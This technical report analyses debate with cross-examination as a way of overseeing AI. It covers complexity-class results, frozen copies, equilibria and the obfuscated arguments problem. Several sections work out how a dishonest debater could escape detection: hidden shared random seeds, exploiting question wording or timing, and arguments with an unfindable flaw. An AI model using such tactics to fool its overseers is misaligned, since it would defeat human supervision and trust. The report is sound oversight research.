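The game for Succinct 3-SAT still works when a black box is added. Fortnow adds one to ordinary 3-SAT by giving each clause a fourth part, which is true if the box answers yes to a string spelled out by some of the variables. In the debate, the person acts as the black box. The judge asks a separate copy of A for the value of each variable in the string, then puts the string to the person. The rest of the game is unchanged, because B only has to know which clause is false and the judge only has to evaluate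 that clause.

Proofs by separated provers fail the test. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser constructed a black box with which such provers can't even prove everything in coNP. The usual method for results like this is to hide a single answer. For example, provers might truthfully claim that a box taking 100-bit questions never answers yes, and convince a verifier who asks the box about a billion (2³⁰) questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, so at least one has a probability of no more than 2⁻⁷⁰ of being asked. If the box's answer to that question were changed to yes, the claim would be false, but provers who answered exactly as before would still convince the verifier almost every time.

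A debate settles the same claim in one move, without frozen copies. B names the question that gets a yes, and the judge asks the box that question.

Fortnow also showed that the encoding is missing the values of the black box's multilinear extension. When an arbitrary black box is extended to supply these values along with its ordinary answers, a single prover and a coin-tossing verifier can again handle all of PSPACE. Fortnow suggested looking for similar results with several provers. People can't supply the extension values, so this result doesn't help with a human judge.

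Fortnow also criticized the 1988 result's rules for consulting the box. A proof for a NEXP problem can be exponentially long, so it can contain an exponentially long question for the box, which a polynomial-time verifier has no time to ask. He found that even with this fixed, there is a box for which protocols with separated provers can't handle every coNP problem.

The debate result needs the same care, because a NEXP machine that may put exponentially long questions to the box can solve problems that are out of the judge's reach. The game therefore matches NEXP for every box only when questions to the box have polynomial length. In the small NP version, Fortnow avoided this problem by letting the checker mark the two ends of a stretch of the proof and ask the box about everything in between. The limit on length doesn't matter when the box is a person, because no person could read an exponentially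 long question.

The pattern extends in both directions from NEXP:

| Class | Enough if the proof may fail with a black box | Enough with a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two separated provers, who may be in league | Two competing provers, with access to frozen copies of each other |
| RE | Two separated provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers who can pass pointers into a table of any size |

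RE contains every problem whose yes-answers some program will eventually confirm. Provers who share entangled quantum bits can get correlated measurement results, but they can't use the entanglement to send each other messages. A pointer is a label for a position in a table too big to write out.

The debate result in the right-hand column requires B to compete against A and to play well. If B wanted A to win, it could name a clause that A's table satisfies, and the judge would never learn that another clause was broken. Separated provers don't have to compete, because the verifier can use its coin tosses to catch them even when they conspire.

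### Freezing either debater

The rules written by Barnes and colleagues let either debater question copies of the other, so the common shorthand for the claim, "cross-examination equals NEXP", is probably false under those rules.

If the question is whether a formula has *no* solution, the debater who answers "no" claims to have a solution, so the judge should freeze that debater. The game then works as before, with the roles exchanged. Swapping yes and no turns the problems in NEXP into the problems of a class called coNEXP, so a debate in which the judge may freeze either debater settles every problem in both classes. If such debates settled only the problems in NEXP, NEXP would contain coNEXP, and the two classes would be equal. Nobody has proved that they are, and most complexity theorists expect that they aren't.

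Suppose both debaters are frozen in turn. A commits to a table, and then B, who knows A's table, commits to an exponentially long refutation of it. A must then point to an error in the refutation. The winning condition is now "there is a table for A such that, for every table for B, A can find an error", which has one more alternation than before. Each further freeze can add another, as each turn does in an ordinary debate. With polynomially many freezes, all the tables together still fit in exponential memory, so a machine with that much memory can work out the winner by backtracking. The full rules might therefore reach well beyond NEXP, though not beyond what can be solved with exponential memory.

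This analysis assumes that the freezes come in a fixed order and that each debater knows the earlier tables. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, both debaters write their arguments at the same time. If the judge then freezes both of them, neither can adapt its table to the other's, and there may be no best table for either side. For instance, if A wins when a copy of A and a copy of B give the same bit, and B wins when they differ, the loser would always have won by giving the opposite bit.

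Barnes and colleagues worry about a harder form of this problem. A debater benefits if its copies agree with one another, but it may also benefit if its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict what they will agree on. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates who choose different moves lose. The other team can predict any move chosen by a fixed rule, but teammates who choose at random match only one time in three. Barnes and colleagues think this kind of game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle down. In the game for Succinct 3-SAT, an honest A doesn't need secrecy, because a real solution wins even if B can predict every row of it, but a dishonest A could gain a great deal from secrecy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks in its research agenda under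 what conditions methods for supervising stronger AI systems have desirable equilibria, and it lists cross-examination among the debate protocols to study.

Hubinger, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), avoided the word "equals". He compared debate with other ways to train models on human judgement, and wrote that a method *accesses* a class if it passes the following test. For every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time must have some way of responding during training such that any model that is optimal under those responses solves the problem. The person needn't be able to check the model's answers. His list places each method at the highest class that anyone had proved it could access:

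| Class | Methods |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Debate; amplification, where a model imitates a person who can consult the model; recursive reward modelling, where models help a person evaluate other models |
| EXP | Market making, where one model predicts a person's eventual answer and another produces arguments that change the prediction |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
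| R (all problems that some program can solve in a finite time) | Amplification or market making, with pointers to texts of any length |

Hubinger stressed that these are only lower bounds. A later proof soon raised one of them by showing that plain amplification reaches EXP, and an update to the post refers readers to it.

One commenter questioned what such a list can tell us about safety. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal models that these proofs describe, so arguments that a method is safe because its optimal models are honest don't apply to anything we could train. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm would converge with unlimited resources is a reason to trust it somewhat more. The same commenter thought the classes worked better as an analogy, since they describe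 how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve a 3-SAT formula with fewer than ten clauses, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

### When A writes everything down

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses "cross-examination" to mean pointing to an error in a written computation. The paper defines the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the least number of bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly, with no limit on how much the debaters may write.

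The first step is to show that the judge needs to read very little. Suppose that computing the winner of an ordinary debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates. After the debate, A writes out that computation, B looks for a wrong gate, and the judge reads only 43 bits. Any problem that an ordinary debate can settle therefore requires the judge to read only about log *n* bits. This is close to the minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge toss coins can lower that bound by no more than three bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

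A judge who reads only *a* log *n* bits can't decide any problem outside PSPACE/poly, however much the debaters write. Each bit determines which of two places the judge reads next, so there are fewer than nᵃ places it might read. The debaters can leave out every round that contains none of those places. A later statement may depend on an omitted round, but an honest debater can imagine any legal reply to its own missing statement and continue from there. This shortens the debate to polynomial length, which puts the problem in PSPACE/poly.

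In the game for Succinct 3-SAT, the judge reads the *m* bits of B's clause number and three answers. Since *m* can grow polynomially with the length of the input, the clause number can direct the judge to any of exponentially many rows of A's table. With frozen copies, A doesn't have to write those rows down. If clause numbers had only about log *n* bits, the formula would have polynomially many clauses, so A could write out its whole table before B spoke, and freezing A would add nothing.

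## What happens to the proof when answers are sampled or depend on context

The game for Succinct 3-SAT works because each of A's answers is fixed before B speaks and B knows all of them. Copies of a language model may not meet either condition, since they can sample their answers, react to the wording of a question, or use random digits that B never sees. An example in which A is plainly lying shows how much each of these behaviors damages the proof.

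A claims that 1,048,577 items carry distinct 20-bit labels. Only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such labels exist, so at least two items must share one. The judge could reject the claim just by counting. This makes it a good test of whether questioning can expose a lie, because we already know that A is lying. No source uses this example, so the calculations about labels are this report's own.

If A remembers the questions, it can keep this lie going by giving each new item an unused label. It runs out of labels only when someone asks about the last item.

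### Fixed answers that B knows

If A is a committed oracle, two questions are enough. B searches A's table for two items with the same label and sends the judge their 21-bit numbers. The judge asks one copy of A for the first item's label and another copy for the second's, reads 40 bits in total, and sees that the labels match. Even with 100-bit labels and 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 items, B sends only 202 bits and the judge reads 200.

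B should also be allowed to name the same item twice. A then loses if the copies give two different items the same label or give one item two labels. Repeating an item helps B only if the copies can disagree, since a fixed table always gives an item the same label.

### Copies that each draw their own answer

Suppose every copy of A picks a label at random each time it is asked. Two different items then get the same label only once in 1,048,576 checks on average, so A's impossible claim passes almost every time. But if B names one item twice, the two copies give it different labels almost every time, and A loses.

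A doesn't do very well by trying to keep its answers consistent enough to pass repeated questions but varied enough to avoid matches between items. Each item has a label that A's copies give most often. There are more items than labels, so two items have the same most common label. Let *t* be the probability of that label for whichever of the two items gets it less often.

- If B names both items, both copies give the shared label with probability at least *t*².
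- If B names the less predictable item twice, the copies disagree with probability at least 2*t*(1 − *t*) when *t* is above 1/2, and at least 1/2 otherwise.

Raising *t* makes a match more likely and a disagreement less likely. The two bounds cross at *t* = 2/3, where both equal 4/9. So however A mixes its answers, B has a check that catches it at least 44% of the time, and A passes ten such checks with probability at most 0.3%.

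For this, B only has to predict how often A gives each answer, not any single answer. Barnes and colleagues assume B knows this distribution even when A won't answer consistently.

The same rounding repairs the proof for 3-SAT. For each variable, take whichever value A's copies give more often, or either one if they are tied. The formula has no solution, so these values make some clause false, and B names that clause. Each of the three copies gives the chosen value at least half the time, and the draws are independent, so the clause comes out false with probability at least 1/8. Barnes and colleagues use majority answers in the same way in their sketch for an exponentially long computation, but the 1/8 figure is this report's own calculation.

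B cannot always find a clause that fails with probability above 1/8. In the formula with eight clauses over *x*, *y* and *z*, if A's copies toss a fair coin for every value, each clause fails with probability exactly 1/8. B would have won every time if the answers were fixed, but with these random answers a dishonest A wins a single check with probability 7/8. The judge therefore has to run many checks and decide how many failures to allow.

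The 1/8 figure also depends on each check using only three answers. A check that needs 20 yes-or-no answers might catch A less than once in a million tries. B can get around this by looking for an unsteady answer. If each of the 20 copies gives its likelier answer at least 97% of the time, the check catches A more than half the time. Otherwise, at least one answer is less steady, and asking for it twice produces a contradiction more than 5% of the time.

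### Honest copies that sometimes slip

Now suppose the formula does have a solution and A knows it, but each copy independently gives the wrong value 1% of the time. The solution makes at least one of the three parts of every clause true. A check can fail only if the copy asked about that part gives the wrong value, so it fails at most 1% of the time. In 200 checks, an honest A can expect at most 2 failures, while a dishonest A can expect at least 25 if B picks the right clause.

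If a single contradiction of its claim makes A lose, an honest A loses up to 87% of these debates. If A loses only after ten or more failures, an honest A loses at most about one debate in 25,000, and a dishonest A wins at most about one in 9,000. The threshold works because it uses the difference between failure rates of 1% and 12.5%, which a rule against any contradiction discards.

The rule that lets B ask about ten times and show the judge one answer is closer to zero tolerance, since B needs only one stray answer. Showing the judge all ten answers would fix most of the problem, since the judge could then distinguish one odd answer from five.

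The 1988 theorem about separated provers doesn't tolerate noise either. The verifier of Fortnow and colleagues requires a unanimous answer from each group of provers, and honest provers always pass this test only because they never make errors. With groups of 50 and a 1% error rate per prover, a single group would be unanimous about 61% of the time, and 20 groups would all be unanimous about once in 23,000 tries.

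However, a threshold only helps with errors that vary from sample to sample. The 1% has to hold for each question, not just on average over the table. Suppose A truthfully claims that a million items have distinct labels, but always gives one item the label of another. B knows this, names that pair 200 times, and gets 200 failures. The judge can't tell this table from a lie. Running more copies of A doesn't help, because they all repeat the mistake.

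### Random digits that B can't see

B can cope with independent randomness, but shared randomness is much harder to handle. Suppose all of A's copies hold the same string of random digits, the hidden seed, and use it to choose which two items share a label. Every other item gets its own label. The copies now agree whenever B repeats a question, so repeating questions exposes nothing.

If B doesn't know the seed, it can only search. If it asks for the labels of 1,000 items, it can compare 499,500 pairs out of about 550 billion, so it has about a one in 1.1 million chance of finding the shared label. For an even chance, it would need to ask for roughly 741,000 labels. Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't help, because seeing distinct labels gives no clue to where the matching pair is. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either, because B lacks information.

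(A has to place the shared label with some care. If it used the seed to pick every label independently, many items would share labels, and B would find a match within 1,000 questions about 38% of the time.)

B faces the same search in Succinct 3-SAT. The labels claim translates into a formula with a group of clauses for each pair of items, and each group requires the pair's labels to differ. A's table violates a clause in only one of those 550 billion groups, and an exponentially large formula can have far more places to look. B can use frozen copies to avoid this search only if B already knows most of the answers.

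The proof by Babai and colleagues doesn't have this weakness. A seed only selects one oracle from a large collection, and their coin-tossing verifier would very probably catch any oracle in it without knowing that oracle's table in advance. But their proof can't replace the debate proof when part of the question depends on a person's judgement.

### Does B know what A knows?

Because the debaters are copies of each other, Barnes and colleagues infer that B knows A's answer wherever A would answer consistently, and knows the distribution of A's answers elsewhere. That knowledge is enough for fixed tables and independent sampling, but not for a hidden seed. In the labels example, B can know the full distribution, in which each item is equally likely to have any of the labels and exactly one pair matches, and still have no idea which pair it is.

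The analysed case also assumes that A gives one particular value for each bit more than half the time. This is true once the seed is fixed, but to someone who can't see the seed, every bit of every label looks like a fair coin toss, so B has no majority table to work from.

A commenter on the post questioned whether a copy of a debater knows what the original knows, even when no random digits are involved, because the two can spend their effort on different things. He imagined racing a copy of himself, with a separate puzzle for each of them. Both can see both puzzles and each other's thoughts, but each would do best to concentrate on his own puzzle and would end up knowing little about the other's. Similarly, in a debate, A might work out the details of its labelling while B works on something else.

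The reply was that the debaters should share not only weights but also activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text. A and B could be two output stages, or "heads", on top of one network, or a single head consulted twice. Whatever the network had computed about A's position would then be available to B. According to the reply, there was a fair amount of uncertainty about this sort of detail, but less than about whether the whole approach would work.

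Sharing activations answers the puzzle objection better than the hidden-seed objection. It gives B whatever the network computed before the two heads split. But a language model's random draws usually happen outside the network, when a program picks the next word from the probabilities the network produced. If A's words include private notes that its copies can read and B can't, those notes can hold a seed, and the shared activations don't have to reveal it.

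There are two direct ways to deal with this, both worked out here. The people running the debate can give each copy fresh random digits and delete A's private notes, which restores independent sampling. Alternatively, they can freeze A, including its notes, and then show everything to B. An honest A loses nothing either way, because it doesn't need secrecy.

The substitutes that Barnes and colleagues designed for human debaters address the same gap. In one version, debaters write notes about what they mean, which both sides can see but the judge cannot. In another, if an answer surprises the challenger, the debate returns to the point the question was about, the examined debater confirms the answer, and the two continue from there. If a debate ends without any backtracking, both sides could predict the answers they needed. But the team warns that this can take exponentially long. With the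 labels, for instance, each surprise teaches B the label of one more item, so an uncooperative A could force hundreds of thousands of restarts.

### Questions that name the comparison

Even if A's copies use no randomness, a badly worded question can let A avoid being caught. Suppose the judge asks one copy, "B says that items 17 and 40,312 share a label. What is the label of item 17?", and asks another copy the same thing about item 40,312. The copies can label whichever item has the lower number with twenty zeros, and the other with nineteen zeros and a one. They never communicate, and each would always answer the same question the same way. But the two items named in a question always get different labels, so A needs only two labels to defend its claim about a million items.

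A is still technically a committed oracle, because its table has a fixed row for every possible wording. But item 17 has a separate row for each of the 1,048,576 other items it could be compared with, and nothing forces those rows to agree. The proof requires a single answer for each item, regardless of which other item it is compared with.

The most obvious remedy is for the judge to always ask "What is the label of item …?" and change only the number. Each copy must also be asked about only one item, as in the game for Succinct 3-SAT. Then only the item's number can affect the answer, and A's table shrinks to one label per item.

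The judge has to ask for the label itself. If the judge asked, "Do items 17 and 40,312 have different labels?", A could say yes about every pair and never contradict itself. Commenters on the post found a similar problem with the human version of the rule, in which a debater and a partner answer the same yes-or-no question separately. The two could agree always to say yes. One commenter suggested negating the question at random, so that one of them hears "is it a dog?" and the other hears "is it not a dog?". That catches people who say yes without thinking, but A could still say no whenever it is asked whether two labels are the same. The commenter also preferred asking for the whole answer, and gave the example of a guessing game where a player keeps changing the secret word to another one that fits every clue so far. Making the player say the word constrains them much more than asking another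 yes-or-no question.

Timing and order can leak information too. If a copy knew it was always asked second, it could use different labels from the copy asked first, and no two items would ever match. B could catch this by naming the same item twice. Babai and colleagues define their model to exclude messages hidden in the timing, but they note that a verifier could get the same protection by using only the input's length to fix in advance who speaks to whom and when.

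Fixed wording also protects honest debaters. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the challenger writes its own questions. It has no reason to help a dishonest A by naming both items, but it has a reason to confuse an honest A. A commenter pointed out that a challenger could ask about something obscure and irrelevant, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. Two honest copies might well answer differently.

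Most arguments don't have a list of numbered items. In one physics debate, the useful question was whether "the iceberg's displacement" in the third claim meant the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the ice. Nobody could have written that question before the debate began, and a copy needs to see the third claim to answer it.

### Asking a copy that has seen less

Where the wording can't be fixed, B can repeat a question to a copy of A with less of the surrounding text. Suppose A gives two items the same label when asked about each separately, but changes one of the labels when a question names both. B can ask for the changed label again from a copy whose context leaves out the comparison, and show the judge the difference. The two-prover consistency test uses the same idea, since the second prover is given only one of the questions put to the first.

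Barnes and colleagues use this at the end of their sketch, when A has heard the entire debate and knows which step is in dispute. If A changes a bit to make the step look valid, B asks copies of A from the start of the game the same question. Each copy gives the original bit more than half the time, so ten tries produce at least one contradiction with probability above 99.9%.

A different answer isn't always a sign of cheating, though. A copy that has seen less may be missing a definition, or may repeat a mistake that A has since noticed. The full rules allow some honest corrections, because a debater can concede an objection and make it part of its own argument. But if A changes an answer without conceding anything, the judge has to work out whether the text the copy didn't see explained the question or revealed B's attack.

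This is why it matters when the copy is frozen. In the labels game, A makes its claim, B names a pair, and A defends itself. A copy frozen right after the claim has to answer without knowing the pair, but one frozen after the defence already knows it and can use the two-label trick, even if the judge's question mentions only one item.

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, B chooses when to freeze A by choosing which text to ask about. B should ask about the original claim rather than A's latest reply. But if B freezes A before A has explained how the items are numbered, different copies may number them differently, which would make an honest A look inconsistent. The best time is after A has given its definitions and before B hints at its attack.

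### When both sides want to move last

If the copies are frozen early and get fresh randomness and neutral questions, A can't coordinate a secret labelling, so B can catch A. This doesn't show that training would ever settle on that outcome.

The rock-paper-scissors teams of Barnes and colleagues, whose members must match without agreeing on a move in secret, show the difficulty. To put numbers on it, let a win count as 1 and a loss as −1, with a draw if both teams fail to match. (The scoring and the calculations are worked out here.)

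If all four players choose at random, each team matches one time in three and the average score is 0. One team can improve on this by always playing rock. It then matches every time, so it wins whenever the other team doesn't match, which is two times in three. When the other team does match, the first team is equally likely to win, draw or lose. Its average score is therefore 2/3. But the other team can predict this and always play paper, which wins every time. The first team then switches to scissors, and so on.

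No mixture of moves stops the cycle, because whatever the two teams are doing, at least one of them gains by changing. Suppose a team sometimes fails to match. Its opponents could always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. Their average score over these three plans is positive, so at least one of the plans has a positive score. If a team always matches, it must be playing one fixed move, since it has no secret way to coordinate, and some other move beats that one.

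This treats each team as a single player. If we count the four players separately, an equilibrium does exist, because when everyone plays at random, no player gains by changing strategy alone. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) counts players separately in games between two teams of two, and proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist but may be very hard to find.

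However, separate players are a poor model of frozen copies, since one change to a model's weights changes every copy at once. It is more accurate to treat A as one player that keeps forgetting what it has already been asked. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) studies such players. Their games may have no equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for two players with opposed interests when only one forgets.

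The labels game also has no equilibrium if A is dishonest, A's copies sample independently, and B has to choose its checks without seeing A's current strategy. However B spreads its checks over the pairs, A has a fixed table that B catches with probability at most one in 550 billion. (If A placed the shared label at random, B would catch it that often on average, so at least one placement does no worse for A.) But whatever A's copies do, B has a check that catches them with probability at least 4/9. In an equilibrium both sides would be playing best responses, so the probability of catching A would have to be both at most one in 550 billion and at least 4/9, which is impossible.

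So the result depends on which side can adapt to the other. Two single players with opposed interests don't have this problem, and *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains why with von Neumann's minimax theorem. A player who has to reveal a strategy first can reveal the probability of each move instead of a definite move, and with the right probabilities does as well as by going second.

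Schulman and Vazirani (2019) proved in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* that this fails for teams whose members randomise separately. Their main example is very close to the rock-paper-scissors teams. Each player picks 0 or 1, and a unanimous team beats one that isn't. If both are unanimous, one team wins when the two choices are equal and the other wins when they differ. The team that commits first does best if each member tosses a fair coin. It then wins only if all its coins land on the one value that beats its opponents' unanimous choice, which happens one time in four for a team of two and about one time in a thousand for a team of ten. With enough players, the team that commits last is almost certain to win.

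The rock-paper-scissors teams also gain about 1.31 points, on a scale from −1 to 1, by moving last instead of first. This is close to the limit of 4/3 that Schulman and Vazirani prove for teams of two with three moves each.

They also measure what a team loses when its members can't share randomness hidden from the other side, and they call this loss the *defensive gap*. A hidden seed would provide such randomness. If each rock-paper-scissors team had one, its members could pick the same random move every time, and the game would have its usual equilibrium, with each move played a third of the time. The labels game would also have an equilibrium, in which A hides the shared label at random and B picks pairs at random. But B would win only one check in 550 billion, so a dishonest A would nearly always win.

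The NEXP proof avoids the problem by having A give its table before B names a clause. This order matters only when the formula has no solution. B then wins by choosing a clause in response to A's table, since no single clause works against every table. The claim about optimal play therefore holds without an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that B moves last and can see A's table.

Training doesn't provide that order automatically. If developers update A and B in turn, A can move its shared label each time B learns where it was. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) notes that some learning methods are known to converge for two players with opposed interests, but games between teams are harder because the value of the game can depend on who commits first. Two trained debaters could therefore keep cycling through strategies without ever reaching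 the play that the theorem describes. To win reliably, B has to work out A's current table after the freeze, since what it learned about A's earlier answers may be out of date.

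## What a debater of realistic size can commit to, and what its opponent can find

The proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP puts no limit on what A can hold in its table or how well B can search it. A real debater has a fixed number of weights and limited time to compute, which restricts both the solutions a frozen copy of A can hold and the lies B can expose.

### The tables a network can hold

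A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights. Run without randomness, networks of this design can therefore produce at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) different answer tables in any given debate. There are more ways than that to assign true or false to 2⁴⁴ variables, so there are some tables of that length that no such network can produce. With 100-bit variable numbers, these networks can produce almost none of the possible tables.

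But A needs only one solution, which may be simple. For example, if every clause contains at least one variable without a "not", a network that always answers "true" satisfies the formula, however long it is. So A can commit to a solution for every solvable formula only if each one has a solution simple enough for a network to hold.

Suppose A's network fits in p(n) bits for some polynomial p and answers each question in polynomial time. A can win the game for Succinct 3-SAT exactly when *there is* a network of this kind whose answers make the clause true *for every* clause number. The network and the clause number are both short, and the judge can test any pair of them quickly. Problems of this form make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that begins with NP and lies inside PSPACE. An ordinary debate settles them in two moves. A writes its weights into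 the transcript, and B names a clause. The judge then runs the network to check that clause.

If some polynomial p is large enough for every formula that has a solution, then Succinct 3-SAT belongs to that second level. Since Succinct 3-SAT is NEXP-complete, NEXP would equal PSPACE, and cross-examination couldn't settle anything that ordinary debate can't. If no polynomial is large enough, as most complexity theorists expect, then for every polynomial limit, some formulas have solutions but none that fits. A would lose on such a formula despite being right, because any table it could offer would have a broken clause. Either way, an A of polynomial size doesn't take this game beyond PSPACE.

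*In search of an easy witness* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson, 2002) proved that small circuits can solve every problem in NEXP if and only if NEXP equals MA. The first condition amounts to every solvable formula having a simple solution. In MA, A gives the judge one short proof, which the judge checks using coin tosses, so B has no role. The paper's idea was to search only among tables that small circuits can produce. With 100-bit variable numbers there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) tables, but circuits described by a million bits can produce at most 2^1,000,000 of them. If simple solutions always existed, an exponential-time machine could try every small circuit instead of guessing.

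Babai and colleagues had already proved a similar result for EXP. They showed that honest provers need only the power of EXP to prove answers to problems in EXP. If small circuits could solve all those problems, they could also compute the provers' answers. A prover could then send these circuits to the verifier, who would toss its coins and question them in private. The circuits can't communicate or change once the verifier has them, so they would serve as well as separated provers, and EXP would equal MA. The same argument applies to frozen copies, because the judge can receive and run any copy that is small enough to send.

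Ruling out small circuits for NEXP is hard. *NEXP not in P/poly?* (2003), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, argued that this should be much easier than ruling them out for NP, because NEXP is so much larger, but still described it as at the limit of what anyone could prove.

### The power an honest debater needs

Even if a simple solution exists, A has to find it. For problems in EXP, A at least knows which table to use. It runs the machine and records what each square of the computation contains. *why there isnt simpler proof of ikw* (2009), a post on a Carnegie Mellon blog, describes how Meyer used this fact. If EXP has small circuits, one of them gives the contents of every square, and a machine with polynomial memory can find it by trying all small circuits.

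A machine for a NEXP problem also makes guesses, so it may have many accepting runs, and all of A's copies must answer from the same one. Fortnow and colleagues pointed out that their upper bound therefore doesn't determine how powerful honest provers must be, because the provers have to produce an accepting set of guesses, while a NEXP machine only has to confirm that one exists. The provers could agree to use the first accepting set in alphabetical order, but they would also have to know that every earlier set fails. That takes the second level of the *exponential hierarchy*, the counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy for exponentially long strings. Fortnow and colleagues didn't know whether provers with only the power of NEXP would be enough.

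The same gap between holding an answer and finding it appears at ordinary sizes. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. Either prime would fit in a short email, but nobody has a practical way to compute it from the product.

### Perfect play and machines we can build

The commenters on Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about whether we can learn anything about real systems from proofs of this kind. One objected that the safety arguments assume perfect play. If we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, and P is smaller than PSPACE, no debater we build will play perfectly.

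If limited computing power hurts the honest side more than the dishonest side, a method that rewards honesty under perfect play could reward lying in practice. I'm not claiming that the methods are dangerous, but I think this is a stronger objection than "real models are imperfect", because the two sides needn't be imperfect in the same way. Cross-examination is especially vulnerable to this problem, since an honest A may not even be able to store the winning table.

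The defender replied that the critic was reading P too literally. Hubinger assumes for his proofs that people can solve every problem in P. Combined with the critic's limit on machines, this implies that no machine can solve a problem that people can't, which is plainly false. So P must mean something looser, such as what a judge can do with reasonable effort, and each proof illustrates how a method lets the judge supervise work beyond that.

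On this reading, the defender found the original proof for debate the most convincing, because narrowing down a disagreement is both how a debate solves a PSPACE problem and why we might expect it to expose a lie. Proofs in which a model imitates a Turing machine step by step seemed less convincing, since trained models are unlikely to work that way. Hubinger agreed that his results were something like analogies.

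Another commenter gave an example of why going beyond P may be the wrong thing to look for. If nobody has a good method for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, and an AI invents one and runs it, the AI has done something people couldn't do, even though the problem was already in P.

By the end, the two sides were fairly close. The defender accepted that results about perfect play don't automatically carry over to real models, and that a method needs guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. I think anyone who relies on the analogy between perfect play and real models should have to show that it holds. For cross-examination, the analogy suggests that a judge can hold A to far more than the judge could ever read, but this helps only if a B of realistic size can find the errors in what A has committed to.

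### A flaw that neither side can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a debater's opponent often can't find the flaw in its argument. In their physics debates, people defending a wrong answer could build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, though neither knew which step was wrong. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

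To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in pure logic. Let F be false, and let P be a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater claims "P" and "P implies F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if P is true, and the first if it isn't. The debater then picks another such statement, Q, and supports "P" with two new claims:

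- Q implies P.
- If "Q implies P" is true, then P is true.

If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on Q. The debater can split "P implies F" the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which, so B has about a one in a million chance of picking it.

A judge can barely distinguish the dishonest argument from an honest one of the same length. One who checks 1,000 random claims finds no error in the honest argument, and about 99.9% of the time finds none in the dishonest one either. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Two that Barnes and Christiano drew out had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim at the bottom, which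 Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

Frozen copies don't solve this. Suppose A claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and its copies answer "no" whenever they are asked whether a particular smaller number (other than 1) divides it. Their answers for numbers up to the square root form a table of about 2¹⁰²⁴ rows, with one false entry. A's copies never contradict each other, they have no hidden seed, and B knows that every answer in the table is "no". B can also run a quick test that shows RSA-2048 isn't prime. The judge could confirm the false entry with a single division, but B has to factor RSA-2048 to find it.

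A lying debater can settle every detail of an obfuscated argument in advance, and B still won't be able to find the flaw. The frozen-copy rule was supposed to prevent this by making the liar either contradict itself or commit to a flaw that B could attack.

Barnes and Christiano give a simpler example without frozen copies, in which the dishonest side claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. They didn't expect this case to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments offered no equally obvious way to expose the dishonest side. However, the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence comes mostly from its own debaters' experience.

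One reader suggested that B start a new debate about whether A's argument is of this kind. The reply was that B's reasons may be hard to explain to the judge. An expert who has solved many physics problems may sense that an approach will get messy but be unable to justify this step by step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions it can verify with that power. For debaters in P, that means MA. Another reader proposed having both sides write out their full arguments first and then debate by quoting them. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it limits debate to arguments short enough to write down.

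### Writing the whole argument down

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, builds in that limit by requiring the honest side to win using only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited time. In the basic protocol, A writes out a computation of T steps and B points to one mistake. Each honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements.

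This blocks the RSA trick, because A would have to write out about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. It also answers the critic of Hubinger's post, because a machine could now carry out the honest side's winning strategy. But the method covers only arguments that a person could in principle check by reading them in full. A may supply a solution that would have been hard to find, but the solution and the argument for it must both have polynomial length. The method therefore no longer reaches NEXP, and it uses separate copies only for coin tosses in a second, noisy version of the protocol.

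That noisy version deals with human judgements that vary from one person to the next. It assumes that if every probability of a human "yes" changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount.

Many ordinary arguments fail this condition badly. Suppose people must approve all 1,000 steps of a plan. If each step has a 99.9% chance of approval, the whole plan has a 37% chance. Raising each step's chance to 100% raises the plan's chance to 100% too. A change of 0.1 percentage points per step therefore moves the result by 63 points, so K is at least 630. The protocol saves the judge effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, but here K grows in proportion to the number of steps.

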